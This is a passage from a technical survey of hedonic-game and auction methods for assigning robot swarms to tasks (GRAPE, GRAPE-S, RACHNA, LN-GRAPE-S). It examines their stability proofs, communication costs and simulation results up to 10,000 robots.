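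Because of the cut-off, the potential argument can fail for robots with several capabilities. A robot that has three capabilities, one of which its task needs, gets 0.8 for the overlap. It would leave for a task that needs none of its capabilities but is closer by more than 0.8, and this move lowers $\Phi$. Czarnecki and Dutta say that values must be non-negative for the outcome to be Nash stable, but the potential argument works for all robots only when values can be negative.

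The preferences therefore need to reward a robot for each unmet need it fills, at the same rate for every robot, and include a travel term that doesn't depend on the other robots. The potential does not establish the stated running time, which is on the order of $mn^2$ for $n$ robots and $m$ tasks, because that figure allows for at most $n$ switches and a robot may have reason to switch more than once.

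### A matching or an idle start

GRAPE starts with every robot idle, whereas Czarnecki and Dutta's method never leaves a robot idle, because a task's closeness to a robot is enough to give it a value above zero. This also means a robot will travel to a task where it isn't needed.

Robots that start idle can get stuck that way when a task is worth nothing until several have arrived. This cannot happen with these utilities, even without a matching, because the first robot earns its reward as soon as it fills one need, whether or not others follow.

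The matching affects which stable assignment the robots reach, and sometimes leads to a worse one. In the version of the example where room 1 needs two vacuuming robots, suppose all four robots start idle and choose in turn. Whatever the order, V1 and V2 go to room 1 and V3 and M go to room 2, for a global utility of 6.9. Starting from the matching leads to 6.6, because the first stage allows only one robot per task and so puts V2 in room 2 even though room 1 has space for it.

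In tests with 100 robots, the average number of switches after the first two stages was 0 with two tasks and 1 with ten tasks, and no run had more than 6. In runs with three switches, the assignment before switching had 89% of the final utility on average. These counts can't be compared with GRAPE's because they leave out each robot's first choice. A robot that fills a need also keeps its full reward when others arrive, as long as they don't duplicate its work, whereas in GRAPE its share would shrink. None of Czarnecki and Dutta's tests started with idle robots, so they don't show how much of the speed comes from the matching.

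### Tests with up to 2,000 robots

Czarnecki and Dutta placed robots and tasks at random in a square 100 metres wide. Each robot had at least one of three capabilities. They divided the robots' combined capabilities at random among the tasks' requirements, so total supply always equalled total demand. They ran each setting 20 times.

For 4 to 12 robots and two or four tasks, they compared the results with the best assignment, found by brute force. They also adapted four earlier methods to the same problem. MaxUtility takes the tasks one at a time, lists every coalition of the required size, and picks the one with the highest total utility. AverageUtility works the same way but picks the coalition with the highest average utility. ResourceCentric, which Zhang and Parker published in 2013, also considers what the other tasks lose when a coalition takes robots they could use, and ResourceCentricApprox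 is a faster approximation of it.

| Method | Best average, % of optimum | Worst average, % of optimum | Time for 12 robots and 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czarnecki and Dutta | 91 | 78 | 0.031 ms |
| MaxUtility | 96 | 70 | 0.933 ms |
| AverageUtility | 86 | 53 | 1.27 ms |
| ResourceCentric | 89 | 66 | 1,336 ms |
| ResourceCentricApprox | 94 | 70 | 2.81 ms |

MaxUtility often found better assignments than the hedonic game when there were two tasks, but the hedonic game did better than all the other methods when there were four. But it reached at least 80% of the optimum in only about half of the runs, so the paper's term "near-optimal" is generous.

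The paper also reports results of up to 94% with other values of $b$ and $p$. With $b=1.5$ and $p=0.2$, for instance, the averages for four tasks and 8 to 12 robots were 82% to 86%. Changing the weights also changes which assignment counts as best, so a higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean the tasks get a better mix of robots.

The method's clear advantage is speed. The four earlier methods list possible coalitions, whose number grows exponentially with the number of robots. With 20 robots and six tasks, ResourceCentric took up to 302 seconds, while the hedonic game took 0.003 seconds. For 2,000 robots and 400 tasks, the hedonic game took 1.57 seconds on a laptop. Nobody knows how close that assignment was to the best possible one, because the brute-force comparison stopped at 12 robots.

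These times are for a single computer that already has the position and capabilities of every robot, and they don't include collecting that data or sending out the assignments. Even a Raspberry Pi 3 on a small TurtleBot robot took only 0.32 seconds on average for 100 robots and ten tasks, so one member of the team could do the calculation for everyone. But if that computer failed, the team would have no way to assign tasks. Pusalkar (2026) makes this criticism in *Scalable Coalition Formation for Extremely Large Collectives* and adds that the method cannot adapt when conditions change during a mission.

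### Matching without a central decision

In *Distributed Hedonic Coalition Formation for Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, Dutta, Ufimtsev and colleagues (2021) let the robots switch teams themselves. Inmo Jang, one of GRAPE's designers, was a co-author. A bipartite matching again forms the first coalitions. The robots then exchange messages and change teams asynchronously, without waiting for a common signal.

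Distributing the algorithm removes a protection that the central version has. Suppose two spare mopping robots learn of a room that needs one. If both go there before hearing of the other's decision, each finds its work duplicated, and both may leave again. A potential function rules out endless switching only if robots move one at a time and know the current assignment, so a distributed algorithm also needs a way to settle simultaneous moves. Dutta and colleagues report a proof that their algorithm reaches a Nash stable assignment. In most of their test cases, it earned more utility than an existing technique, by up to 23%, though the typical gain may be much smaller.

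*CF-HMRTA*, a 2025 paper that Dutta co-wrote, returns to bipartite matching and treats some robots as unsuitable for some tasks, for example when a task needs aerial footage. This avoids sending a robot to a task it is unsuited for just because it is close.

### Altruistic robots and limited resources

Other methods for mixed teams still let robots switch coalitions but define a robot's gain differently. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Hedonic Coalition Formation for Distributed Task Allocation in Heterogeneous Multi-agent System*, base each agent's utility on a task's reward, its cost and the mix of agents it requires. They prove that their distributed method reaches a Nash stable partition. Pusalkar and Adams (2026), in *Extremely Large Collective Coalition Formation*, point out that neither Wang, Qiu and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues assessed how much communication their distributed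 methods require.

*A Vision-Driven Evolutionary Game Framework for Distributed Task Allocation* (2026) deals with mixed teams whose tasks need a minimum number of participants. It combines a hedonic game with reinforcement learning. The agents adjust their aspiration levels, the payoffs they treat as good enough, based on experience.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied mixed teams with limited resources. According to Pusalkar and Adams, the method first assigns follower robots to tasks at random rather than by a matching. Leader robots then evaluate the followers' utilities, considering how fully each task would be completed and how much of the available resources it would use. The followers choose coalitions by altruistic preferences until the partition is Nash stable.

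An altruistic robot considers how its choice affects others as well as itself. Suppose a robot gets a utility of 3 from its current task and could get 5 from another, where its arrival would affect nobody. If it leaves, its partner's utility drops from 4 to 1. A selfish robot moves because it gains 2, but a robot that adds up the utilities of everyone in its current coalition and the new one stays, because moving would lower the total by 1.

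Such a robot makes the same choice as one whose utility is its marginal contribution, which in the example is 3 + 3 = 6 on the present task and 5 on the other. The game is therefore hedonic with this form of altruism, even though the robot takes into account a coalition it would no longer belong to. Because global utility is the potential, one-at-a-time moves end from any starting point, including a random one.

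The result is Nash stable only under the altruistic preferences, since the robot in the example would still gain by leaving if it counted only its own utility. Like the history rule in the drone scheme, this limitation matters mainly if the robots have different owners.

Pusalkar and Adams give a running time on the order of $n\,m^2\,l_{\max}$ for $n$ robots and $m$ tasks, where $l_{\max}$ is the number of iterations until the robots settle. This guarantees a short running time only if $l_{\max}$ has a practical limit, which a potential function does not provide.

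*Learning Altruistic Collaboration in Heterogeneous Multi-Team Systems* (2026) applies altruism to whole teams instead of single robots. One team transfers robots to another according to how much the receiving team gains and how much the giving team loses.

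## Robots with several capabilities: GRAPE-S compared with auctions

Czarnecki and Dutta's robots bring all their capabilities to a task at once, but many robots can use only one at a time. For example, a drone hovering as a radio relay cannot also fly a search pattern. Diehl and Adams (2023) adapted GRAPE to such robots in *GRAPE-S*. They designed it for military and disaster-response missions, where hundreds of robots must agree within about five minutes over an improvised radio network.

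In these missions each task has a fixed value, and the team earns it only if enough robots provide each capability the task needs. Diehl and Adams judge an assignment by the total value of the completed tasks, called mission utility here. It differs from global utility, which is the sum of the individual robots' utilities.

### Choosing a task and a capability

A robot in GRAPE-S chooses a task together with one of its own capabilities. As before, let $s_{t,q}$ be the number of robots with capability $q$ that task $t$ needs. Let $c_{t,q}$ be the number using $q$ there, including the robot itself. The robot's utility is

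$$u_i(t,q)=\frac{r_{t,q}}{s_{t,q}}\;e^{\,1-c_{t,q}/s_{t,q}},$$

where $r_{t,q}$ is the value of meeting that requirement. This is GRAPE's peaked reward, applied to each requirement separately. Diehl and Adams set $r_{t,q}=s_{t,q}$, which leaves only the exponential. If a task needs four cameras, a lone camera robot gets 2.12. With two there, each gets 1.65, with three 1.28, with four exactly 1, and with five 0.78. Helping to fill an unmet requirement is therefore always worth at least 1, and being on an overfilled one is always worth less than 1.

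Social inhibition holds because each robot that joins a requirement lowers the utility of every robot on it, while robots using other capabilities on the same task don't affect that utility. The robots differ only in which requirements they can choose. Any two robots on the same requirement get the same utility, so Rosenthal's potential applies if we treat each requirement as a separate task, and the robots eventually stop switching, whatever order they move in. They exchange copies of the partition as in GRAPE, except that ties go to the more recent copy instead of the one with the higher random number.

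As with Czarnecki and Dutta's utilities, if a team has exactly the robots its tasks need and each robot has one capability, every Nash stable assignment completes every task. The same is true if every robot has every capability.

When capabilities only partly overlap, a stable assignment can leave tasks undone. Suppose one task needs a camera, another needs a radio relay and a third needs a gripper. Robot 1 has a camera and a relay, robot 2 has a relay and a gripper, and robot 3 has only a camera. Robot 2 takes the relay task, and robots 1 and 3 share the camera task. Robot 2 gets a utility of 1 and would get the same from the gripper task, so it stays. Robot 1 gets 0.37 and would get the same by joining robot 2, so it stays too. Robot 3 can only do the camera task. No robot moves, so the gripper task stays undone.

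### Swapping places

Diehl and Adams added a second stage for such cases and called the result Pair-GRAPE-S. When a task is short of robots and some robot is idle, the idle robot looks for a working robot that could fill the gap and whose current job the idle robot could do. The idle robot takes over that job, and the working robot moves to the task that is short.

This version doesn't let a requirement have more robots than it needs. The limit makes gaps easy to detect, but it also removes an incentive for robots to move to other tasks. For example, robot A has a camera and a gripper, robot B has only a camera, and A has taken a task that needs a camera while another task needs a gripper. In plain GRAPE-S, B joins A's task, which cuts A's utility from 1 to 0.37, so A leaves for the gripper task. With the limit, B has to stay idle, and A has no reason to leave until B offers to take over.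 This probably explains why Pair-GRAPE-S needed its second stage in 111 of 200 simulated trials, far more often than plain GRAPE-S fell short.

Swaps between two robots do not solve every case. In the example with three robots, robot 3 would have to take the camera task, robot 1 the relay task and robot 2 the gripper task at the same time, which no single swap can achieve. The published procedure stops only when no task is short or no robot is idle, so here it would search forever. But Pair-GRAPE-S found the best assignment in every trial that Diehl and Adams ran, so such cases may be rare when each robot has five of ten capabilities.

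### How an auction forms coalitions

In 2006, Vig and Adams, in *Market-Based Multi-robot Coalition Formation*, proposed an auction named RACHNA in which the tasks bid for the robots. A software agent represents each task and can spend up to the task's value. Another agent acts as a broker for each capability and keeps track of the wages of the robots that have it. The auction runs in rounds:

1. Each task agent asks the brokers for the robots it needs.
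2. The brokers find the cheapest suitable robots and quote their current wages plus a small increment.
3. If the task can afford the whole group, it hires them provisionally.
4. Other tasks may then outbid it, which raises wages. The auction ends when a round passes in which no robot changes hands.

In one of Vig and Adams's examples, three tasks have hired nine of ten robots at a wage of 5 each. An urgent task worth 50 arrives and needs three robots. It hires the idle robot for 5, which leaves 45 to bid for two robots working on a task worth 45. That task must pay 5 for its third robot, so it can bid at most 40 for the two. It loses them and stops.

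A fixed wage increment can prevent large coalitions from forming. If each robot's wage must rise by at least 1, a task worth 50 can never cover the wages of 100 robots, even if there are no competing bids. Diehl and Adams therefore also tested a version called RACHNA-dt, with an increment of $1/n$ for $n$ robots. It can form coalitions of any size but may need many more rounds.

Service, Sen and Adams (2014) showed in *A simultaneous descending auction for task allocation* that RACHNA sometimes replaces a task's robots even though the original group could still do the work. Their alternative avoids this by starting every robot's wage above the value of the most valuable task and then lowering wages in steps. The auction assigns robots to a task as soon as their combined wages no longer exceed the task's value. The version that scales best uses bipartite matching to decide which robot would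 do which job within each task.

Suppose there are four robots. Task 1 is worth 30 and needs two robots, and task 2 is worth 48 and needs all four. Task 1 is therefore worth 15 per robot and task 2 only 12. If all wages fall together, they reach 15 first, so two robots go to task 1 and too few remain for task 2. The auction earns 30, although 48 was possible.

GRAPE-S earns nothing in this example. Its only stable split has one robot on task 1 and three on task 2, because the robots spread out roughly in proportion to the tasks' requirements. Setting $r_{t,q}$ to the tasks' values, 30 and 48, gives the same split. Diehl and Adams describe their choice of reward as reasonable when there are enough robots for all the tasks, and they test only such missions.

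### What each method has to communicate

Every GRAPE-S message contains the whole partition, as in GRAPE. The worst-case traffic grows with the network's diameter times the cube of the number of robots.

In an auction, the robots don't need information about what the others are doing. Each capability's broker exchanges prices with the task agents and with the robots that have that capability. With task values up to 50 and wages falling by 1 each round, the descending auction takes at most about 50 rounds, so its traffic grows only in proportion to the number of robots and tasks. For a team of $n$ robots, RACHNA-dt can take on the order of $n^2$ rounds, and its messages to task agents also grow with $n$, so its worst-case traffic grows with $n^3$.

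GRAPE-S also divides the computing load evenly among the robots, while an auction concentrates it on the task agents and brokers. GRAPE-S therefore gains more from running on many machines at once.

### The 2024 viability study

In *The viability of domain constrained coalition formation for robotic collectives*, Diehl and Adams (2024) compared the original GRAPE with two versions each of RACHNA and the descending auction. They posted the study as a preprint before GRAPE-S appeared, so the hedonic game they tested handles only one capability.

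The teams had 25 to 1,000 robots, and the number of tasks was 1%, 10% or 50% of the number of robots. In some teams all the robots were alike, and in others each robot had one or five capabilities from a set of five or ten. Each mission needed exactly the robots available. Diehl and Adams generated 25 random missions for each setting and allowed each method 12 hours per mission on one workstation. A method passed if it always found a solution, took under five minutes, reached over 95% of the possible mission utility and sent under 500 MB in total.

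GRAPE completed every task in all 300 single-capability missions and took at most 3 minutes 53 seconds. No robot changed its first choice. But GRAPE sent 750 MB with 500 robots and 3,000 MB with 1,000, so it passed in only six of the 12 settings it could handle.

These totals equal 3,000 bytes times the square of the number of robots for every team size from 25 to 1,000. A message that lists every robot should get longer as the team grows, so the total should grow with the cube of the number of robots. The simulated messages therefore seem to have had a fixed length, and the figures for small teams may be too high.

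The auctions differed mainly in which missions they could solve at all:

- The original RACHNA found no solution in about 17% to 18% of its trials. It failed in every mission with coalitions of about 100 robots, for the reason described above.
- RACHNA-dt solved every mission and always reached 100% of the possible utility. With 1,000 identical robots that each had five capabilities, it took up to two hours and sent up to 27 gigabytes (GB).
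- One version of the descending auction lists every possible coalition. Diehl and Adams tried it only on teams of 25 and 50, and it still ran out of time or memory in more than a third of the trials.
- The version with bipartite matching solved every mission and never fell below 98% of the possible utility. It never sent more than 662 MB, but took up to 29 minutes with 1,000 robots.

The matching version of the descending auction did best overall, passing in 48 of 60 settings, but the 500 MB limit favoured it. Diehl and Adams knew of no standard limit for such networks, so they based theirs on the amount needed in most of the tests by the method that used the least data. No method passed with 1,000 robots that each had five capabilities, the kind of group GRAPE-S was meant to handle.

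### GRAPE-S with up to 1,000 robots

Diehl and Adams then tested GRAPE-S in the same simulator, on 800 missions with 100, 500 or 1,000 robots. In three of the four kinds of team, the robots either had one capability each or had all of them. GRAPE-S reached 100% of the possible utility with these teams because every stable assignment for them is also the best one. The 200 missions in which each robot had five of ten capabilities are therefore the informative ones, and the table gives each method's worst result in them.

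| Method | Longest time | Most data sent | Lowest share of possible utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAPE-S | 12 min 15 s | over 10 GB | 89.7% |
| Pair-GRAPE-S | 8 min 17 s | several GB | 100% |
| Descending auction | 29 min 29 s | 0.66 GB | 99.9% |
| RACHNA-dt | 27 min 5 s | 27.6 GB | 100% |

GRAPE-S typically did much better than its worst results. In every setting, at least half the missions reached 100%, and only one mission ended below 95%. The median time exceeded five minutes only with 1,000 robots and 500 tasks, where it was 5 minutes 22 seconds.

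These missions were also easier than the general problem. Coalition formation is NP-hard partly because a team with too few robots has to choose which tasks to leave undone. Here the team could complete every task and each robot did one job, so finding the best assignment only meant matching robots to jobs, which a central computer can do in polynomial time with a standard algorithm. The tests show that the robots can find such a matching without a central computer, but they don't show how well the robots would cope with a shortage.

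### 500 robots on a computer cluster

Diehl and Adams also ran the methods on a university computing cluster, because a single simulator hides the delays that a real team would face. Each robot had its own processor core and worked without a common clock, and messages could arrive late or get lost. The teams had 100 or 500 robots, and each run could last an hour.

GRAPE-S finished all 500 trials within five minutes and found the best assignment in 495 of them. The other five reached at least 96.7%. Pair-GRAPE-S found the best assignment every time.

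The descending auction performed badly. With 100 robots and 50 tasks, it took 35 to 57 minutes. With 500 robots and 250 tasks, it never finished within the hour, and the typical mission had reached only 3% to 5% of its possible utility when time ran out. Diehl and Adams counted these partial results as solutions, although few robots had been assigned to tasks. Some auctions that finished also produced poor results, and one with 100 robots reached only 63% of its possible utility. Diehl and Adams suspect that lost or late messages prevented some bids and caused some robots to be sold twice.

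The auction still sent under 500 MB in every trial and was slightly faster than GRAPE-S when 500 robots had five tasks to share. GRAPE-S sent 50 to 120 GB with 500 robots, compared with 0.75 GB for most teams of that size in the central simulation. Diehl and Adams attribute the increase to robots that chose tasks based on outdated information and had to choose again.

Even spread over three minutes, 50 GB is more than two gigabits per second across the whole team. The cluster's fast data-centre network could carry this, but the improvised radio networks that Diehl and Adams have in mind probably could not. The five-minute result therefore depends on a faster network than such a mission is likely to have. A slow network would affect the auction less because the auction sends so little data, though delays would still slow its many rounds. Diehl and Adams recommend auctions for smaller teams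 or for planning before a mission, when there are hours to spare.

The cluster test also assumed that every robot could communicate directly with every other, whereas real robots have limited radio range and buildings block signals. Neither set of tests included robots' positions, travel or breakdowns. Diehl and Adams report no trial on physical robots or over a radio network, and Vig and Adams tested RACHNA only in simulation. Pusalkar and Adams later ran GRAPE-S with 5,000 and 10,000 robots, again in a central simulation with a fully connected network.

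## Ten thousand robots: letting leaders negotiate

Pusalkar and Adams are working towards swarms modelled on salps, jelly-like sea animals that link up in chains of thousands. Robots in such numbers would have to be mass-produced, so 10,000 of them might come in only a few dozen types. In GRAPE-S, all 10,000 robots still negotiate, even if hundreds of them are identical. Pusalkar and Adams have proposed two methods that shrink the negotiation by grouping robots of the same type: LeaderGRAPE-S in 2025 and LN-GRAPE-S (LN stands for "leader negotiation") in 2026.

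### Why GRAPE-S becomes impractical

In Diehl and Adams's GRAPE-S, as in GRAPE, each robot broadcasts a record of every robot's choice each round, and only one robot's change is kept. Even if each of $n$ robots moves just once, the team needs $n$ rounds. In each round, $n$ robots each send a message with $n$ entries. Total traffic therefore grows with $n^3$, so a swarm ten times as large sends 1,000 times as much.

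Suppose 10,000 robots can choose among 5,000 tasks and ten capabilities. One robot's choice fits in two bytes, so a record of every robot's choice takes 20 kilobytes. If every robot moves once, the team sends such a record 100 million times, which adds up to 2 terabytes. A radio network that carries 10 megabits per second in total would need more than 18 days to send that much data.

Pusalkar and Adams report much smaller totals from their simulations. When each robot had one capability, GRAPE-S sent 24 MB with 1,000 robots, 600 MB with 5,000 and 2,400 MB with 10,000. They describe the growth as cubic, but these totals grow with the square of the number of robots, $n$, and equal exactly 24 bytes for each of $n^2$ messages. A 24-byte message can hold three ordinary numbers, such as a counter, a time stamp and the memory address of a record, but not the choices of 10,000 robots. The simulator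 therefore seems to have left out the records themselves, which make up nearly all the traffic. Diehl and Adams's earlier totals for GRAPE also grew with the square of the number of robots.

### LeaderGRAPE-S: a group for each capability

LeaderGRAPE-S adds one leader robot for each capability. All the robots with that capability are the leader's followers, and they run GRAPE-S only among themselves. The leaders coordinate these groups and do no tasks of their own.

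The groups can work separately because a GRAPE-S robot's utility depends only on how many robots use the same capability on the same task. If a task needs four cameras and two grippers, the camera group can fill the camera places without knowing which robots will bring the grippers.

If 10,000 robots divide evenly into ten groups of 1,000, each group sends a thousandth of the original traffic, and all ten together send a hundredth. In the simulations, traffic grew only with the square of the number of robots, so total traffic fell by a factor of ten, from 2,400 MB to 240 MB.

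Robots with two capabilities belong to two groups, so the ten groups have about 2,000 members each. The measured traffic was four times as high, at 960 MB. Pusalkar and Adams considered this too much for the improvised radio networks that such missions depend on, which must also carry messages about the mission.

### LN-GRAPE-S: only the leaders play

In LN-GRAPE-S, only leaders negotiate. Robots with exactly the same capabilities choose one of themselves at random as leader, and the leader decides where they all go, itself included. Robots with a camera and a gripper have a different leader from robots with only a camera. Unlike in GRAPE-S, a robot with both can use both on its task.

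All robots start without a task. The leaders then repeat these steps:

1. For each task that still needs something its robots can provide, a leader works out how many to send. It looks at the largest unmet need among its capabilities and sends that many, or all its unallocated followers if it has fewer.
2. It calculates how much each of these batches would add to the tasks' utility, picks the best one and enters it in its own copy of the record.
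3. The leaders broadcast their copies to each other and keep the one with the most updates. A random number breaks ties, as in GRAPE.

The process ends when no leader can add anything.

Let $s$ be the number of robots with a certain capability that a task needs, and $c$ the number it has. That capability's utility on the task is

$$U(c)=c\,e^{\,1-c/s}.$$

For a task that needs four cameras, the values are:

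| Cameras on the task | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 2.12 | 3.30 | 3.85 | 4.00 | 3.89 |
| Added by the last camera | – | 2.12 | 1.18 | 0.55 | 0.15 | −0.11 |

This is the sum of what each robot would get in GRAPE-S. In GRAPE-S, a fifth camera robot would still join if it had no better option. In LN-GRAPE-S, a fifth camera robot would lower the total, and the limit on batch sizes keeps the leader from sending it.

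A leader's preference is its marginal contribution. For leader $i$, whose robots have the capabilities $Q_i$, the gain from sending a batch to task $t$ is

$$g_i(t)=\sum_{q\in Q_i}\Big[U_{t,q}\big(c_{t,q}\big)-U_{t,q}\big(c^{-i}_{t,q}\big)\Big],$$

where $c^{-i}_{t,q}$ is what the other leaders' robots already supply and $c_{t,q}$ is the supply once the batch is there. If the task in the table has two cameras from another leader, a batch of two more is worth 4.00 − 3.30 = 0.70. An empty task that needs two cameras would be worth 2, so the leader would go there first.

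The formula does not include a task's value, so leaders treat a task worth 50 points the same as one worth 1 point if both need the same robots. This does no harm when there are enough robots for every task, but when there are too few, the formula does not prioritize the more valuable task.

### The potential, and a shorter proof

To prove that the negotiation ends, Pusalkar and Adams add up the utilities of all tasks and capabilities:

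$$\Phi=\sum_t\sum_q U_{t,q}(c_{t,q}).$$

When one leader changes the number of its followers on a task, the only terms of $\Phi$ that change are those for that task and that leader's capabilities, and their total changes by exactly the leader's gain. $\Phi$ is therefore a potential, so the changes must end.

The published rule allows a simpler proof and a tighter bound than the paper gives. A leader places only followers that have no task yet, and the algorithm never takes followers back. Each surviving change therefore uses up at least one idle robot, so $n$ robots allow at most $n$ changes. The paper's bound is the number of leaders times the number of tasks times the largest number of followers. For 45 leaders with about 222 followers each and 5,000 tasks, the paper's bound is about 50 million changes, while the simpler proof gives about 10,000.

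### What it means for the leaders to be content

When leaders are the players, Nash stability means that no leader would gain by changing where its followers go, as long as the other leaders don't move theirs. A leader with 200 followers may have robots in a hundred coalitions at once, whereas an agent in an ordinary hedonic game belongs to exactly one. A leader can also move many robots together, which no agent in GRAPE can do.

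Followers do not choose their own tasks. Suppose a leader has four camera robots, and two tasks need four cameras each. The leader sends all four robots to the first task, for a utility of 4. By GRAPE-S's measure, each robot gets 1 there but would get 2.12 by going alone to the second task, so all four would prefer to switch.

In this example, moving one robot would also raise the leader's total, from 4 to 5.97, and splitting the robots two and two would raise it to 6.59. The result is therefore not Nash stable even for the leader, although the paper's theorem states that the algorithm always reaches a Nash stable partition. Because of the potential, improvements must run out if leaders keep making them. But this leader stops while improvements are still available, because it has no unallocated followers left.

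Stopping early happens to help here, because four robots on one task finish it. Splitting them two and two gives a higher potential but finishes neither task.

This makes no difference to a fleet with one owner. But in a mixed fleet, which GRAPE allows, an organisation would have to let another organisation's robot give orders to one of its own whenever the two robots had the same equipment.

### The tests with 10,000 robots

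Pusalkar and Adams ran GRAPE-S, LeaderGRAPE-S and LN-GRAPE-S on the same missions, with 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 robots. The number of tasks was 1%, 10% or 50% of the number of robots, and each robot had one or two of ten capabilities. They used 25 random missions for each combination, for a total of 450 trials per algorithm. Every team had enough robots to do all its tasks at once.

The table shows the average results for 10,000 robots with two capabilities each.

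| Tasks | Time, GRAPE-S | Time, LeaderGRAPE-S | Time, LN-GRAPE-S | Traffic, GRAPE-S | Traffic, LeaderGRAPE-S | Traffic, LN-GRAPE-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 h 2 min | 57 min | 49 s | 3,341 MB | 960 MB | 0.58 MB |
| 1,000 | 43 h | 5 h 53 min | 1 h 54 min | 4,888 MB | 960 MB | 3.66 MB |
| 5,000 | 107 h 13 min | 8 h 44 min | 24 h 30 min | 5,706 MB | 960 MB | 6.50 MB |

The speed of LN-GRAPE-S depends heavily on the number of tasks. With 100 tasks, each task needs about 100 robots, so a leader can send a large batch. With 5,000 tasks, the average task needs only two robots, so most batches are small and the leaders need many more rounds. They also have 50 times as many tasks to compare in each round. With 5,000 tasks, LeaderGRAPE-S is almost three times as fast as LN-GRAPE-S.

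Some of that work looks avoidable because only one task changes in each round. A leader that kept its earlier scores would usually have to recalculate just one.

Pusalkar and Adams describe LN-GRAPE-S with 5,000 robots as fast enough for near real-time use, by which they mean under five minutes. Whether it meets that limit depends on the mission. With 5,000 robots that had two capabilities each, LN-GRAPE-S took 11 seconds for 50 tasks, 19 minutes for 500 and more than three and a half hours for 2,500. Across the twelve settings with 5,000 or 10,000 robots, LN-GRAPE-S averaged under five minutes in five, LeaderGRAPE-S in one and GRAPE-S in none.

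They also report an average speed-up of 29 times over GRAPE-S, but the speed-up ranged from 1.4 times to more than a thousand, so the average is little help in predicting the speed-up for any particular mission.

GRAPE-S ran on an HP workstation, while the two leader methods ran on Dell workstations of the same model but with different operating system versions. A different workstation could explain part of a small difference in speed, but hardly a hundredfold one.

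### Times on one computer and on real robots

A bigger problem is that one computer did the work of the whole swarm, so the times add up computing that real robots would do in parallel. GRAPE-S would split that work among far more robots. The simulated messages also arrived instantly, and every robot could reach every other.

If the computing divides evenly among 10,000 robots, the 107 hours for the slowest method in the table comes to 39 seconds per robot, and LeaderGRAPE-S needs about three seconds per robot. But in LN-GRAPE-S only the leaders compute. Ten capabilities make 45 different pairs, so 45 leaders would share the 24.5 hours, at about 33 minutes each. On real robots with a perfect network, the slowest method in the table might therefore finish well before LN-GRAPE-S.

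Real networks are imperfect, and GRAPE-S would spend most of its time waiting for messages. The ranking of the three methods in the field would depend mainly on the radio. Pusalkar and Adams plan to test all three in a distributed setting, where Diehl and Adams's auctions did much worse than in the central simulation.

### How much the leaders really have to send

The 6.5 MB reported for LN-GRAPE-S is also too low for the algorithm as published. The leaders finished all 5,000 tasks, and each surviving change sends robots to only one task, so they needed at least 5,000 rounds. With 45 leaders broadcasting in each round, they would have sent at least 225,000 messages, which leaves at most 29 bytes per message.

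A leader's copy of the record lists how much of each of the ten capabilities each of the 5,000 tasks has. At one byte per entry, the copy takes up 50 kilobytes. The leaders would then send at least 11 gigabytes (GB), which would take two and a half hours at 10 megabits per second.

The advantage over GRAPE-S remains after this correction. GRAPE-S's reported traffic was 2.4 times as high with two capabilities per robot as with one, which suggests about 2.4 moves per robot. With the full records included, GRAPE-S's traffic would be nearly 5 terabytes, more than 400 times what the leaders need. The simulations showed an average reduction of 825 times across all settings.

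The leaders could come close to the reported figure by sending only their changes, since a few bytes can specify a task and its number of robots. But a leader that missed one message would then have a wrong record until somebody corrected it. Sending the full record each time would fix such errors. In either case, sending the followers their orders adds little traffic, about 40 kilobytes for 10,000 robots at four bytes each.

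### Where LN-GRAPE-S left tasks undone

LeaderGRAPE-S reached 100% of the possible mission utility in all 450 trials. LN-GRAPE-S did so in every setting except one. With 1,000 robots, ten tasks and two capabilities per robot, it fell short in 60% of the trials. The average there was 89.5% and the lowest result was 62.95%.

Half of the perfect results were certain in advance. They come from the 225 trials in which every robot has only one capability. Each capability then has a single leader, and no other leader can affect the value of that leader's robots. The leader fills one need after another, never sends too many robots, and meets every need before running out of them. The leaders therefore have nothing to negotiate and could have worked without exchanging messages.

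When each robot has two capabilities, leaders compete for the same places and can waste equipment. If a task needs four cameras and one gripper, a leader whose robots each have one of both will send four robots to meet the larger need, leaving three grippers unused. Pusalkar and Adams attribute the poor results to this kind of mismatch. With only ten tasks, a leader has few chances to find one that needs both of its capabilities in equal numbers, and each failed task loses a tenth of the mission's value on average.

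They point out that even the lowest result is above the 50% that Jang and colleagues guarantee for GRAPE, but that guarantee does not apply here. It compares sums of individual utilities in a partition where no robot would gain by moving alone. Mission utility counts only finished tasks, so a task with 99 of the 100 robots it needs earns nothing.

An example with two robots shows how far below 50% the leaders can end up. Robot 1 has a camera and a gripper, and robot 2 has a camera and a radio relay. One task needs a camera and is worth 1 point. The other needs a gripper and is worth 50. The robots could do both, but the two tasks have the same utility for robot 1. If it takes the camera task first, robot 2 has nothing to do and robot 1 would gain nothing by changing tasks, so the result is Nash stable for both leaders. The team earns 1 point out of 51, or 2%.

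In GRAPE-S, robot 2 would crowd robot 1 out of the camera task and into the gripper task. This can't happen in LN-GRAPE-S because it never overfills a requirement. LN-GRAPE-S also has no swapping stage, like the one in Pair-GRAPE-S, to compensate.

Like Diehl and Adams's tests, these don't show what happens when robots are scarce. The leaders ignore the tasks' values, and doing so would matter most during a shortage.

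### How many leaders there can be

LN-GRAPE-S is economical only if there are far fewer leaders than robots, and the number of possible leaders grows quickly with the number of capabilities each robot has. With ten capabilities, there are 10 sets of one and 45 sets of two, so robots with up to two capabilities need at most 55 leaders. If they can have up to five, the number is

$$10+45+120+210+252=637.$$

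In a swarm of 1,000, that could leave fewer than two robots per leader, and the method would differ little from letting every robot negotiate. The bound on total traffic grows with the square of the number of leaders, so going from 55 to 637 leaders multiplies that factor by 134.

Pusalkar and Adams argue that manufacturing will limit the number of leaders by keeping the swarm to fewer than ten capabilities and each robot to fewer than five. Nine capabilities and up to four per robot would still allow 255 leaders, which is small relative to 10,000 robots but not to 1,000. The missions that Diehl and Adams used to test GRAPE-S exceeded these limits, with ten capabilities in total and five per robot.

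Treating robots with the same equipment as interchangeable also ignores where they are and how much charge they have left. The simulations did not include positions or travel. In a swarm spread over several kilometres, a leader that sends any four camera robots may pick four from the far end. It could choose the nearest ones after the negotiation, but by then the number of robots for each task is fixed. Having separate leaders for separate areas would take distance into account earlier, but would require more leaders.

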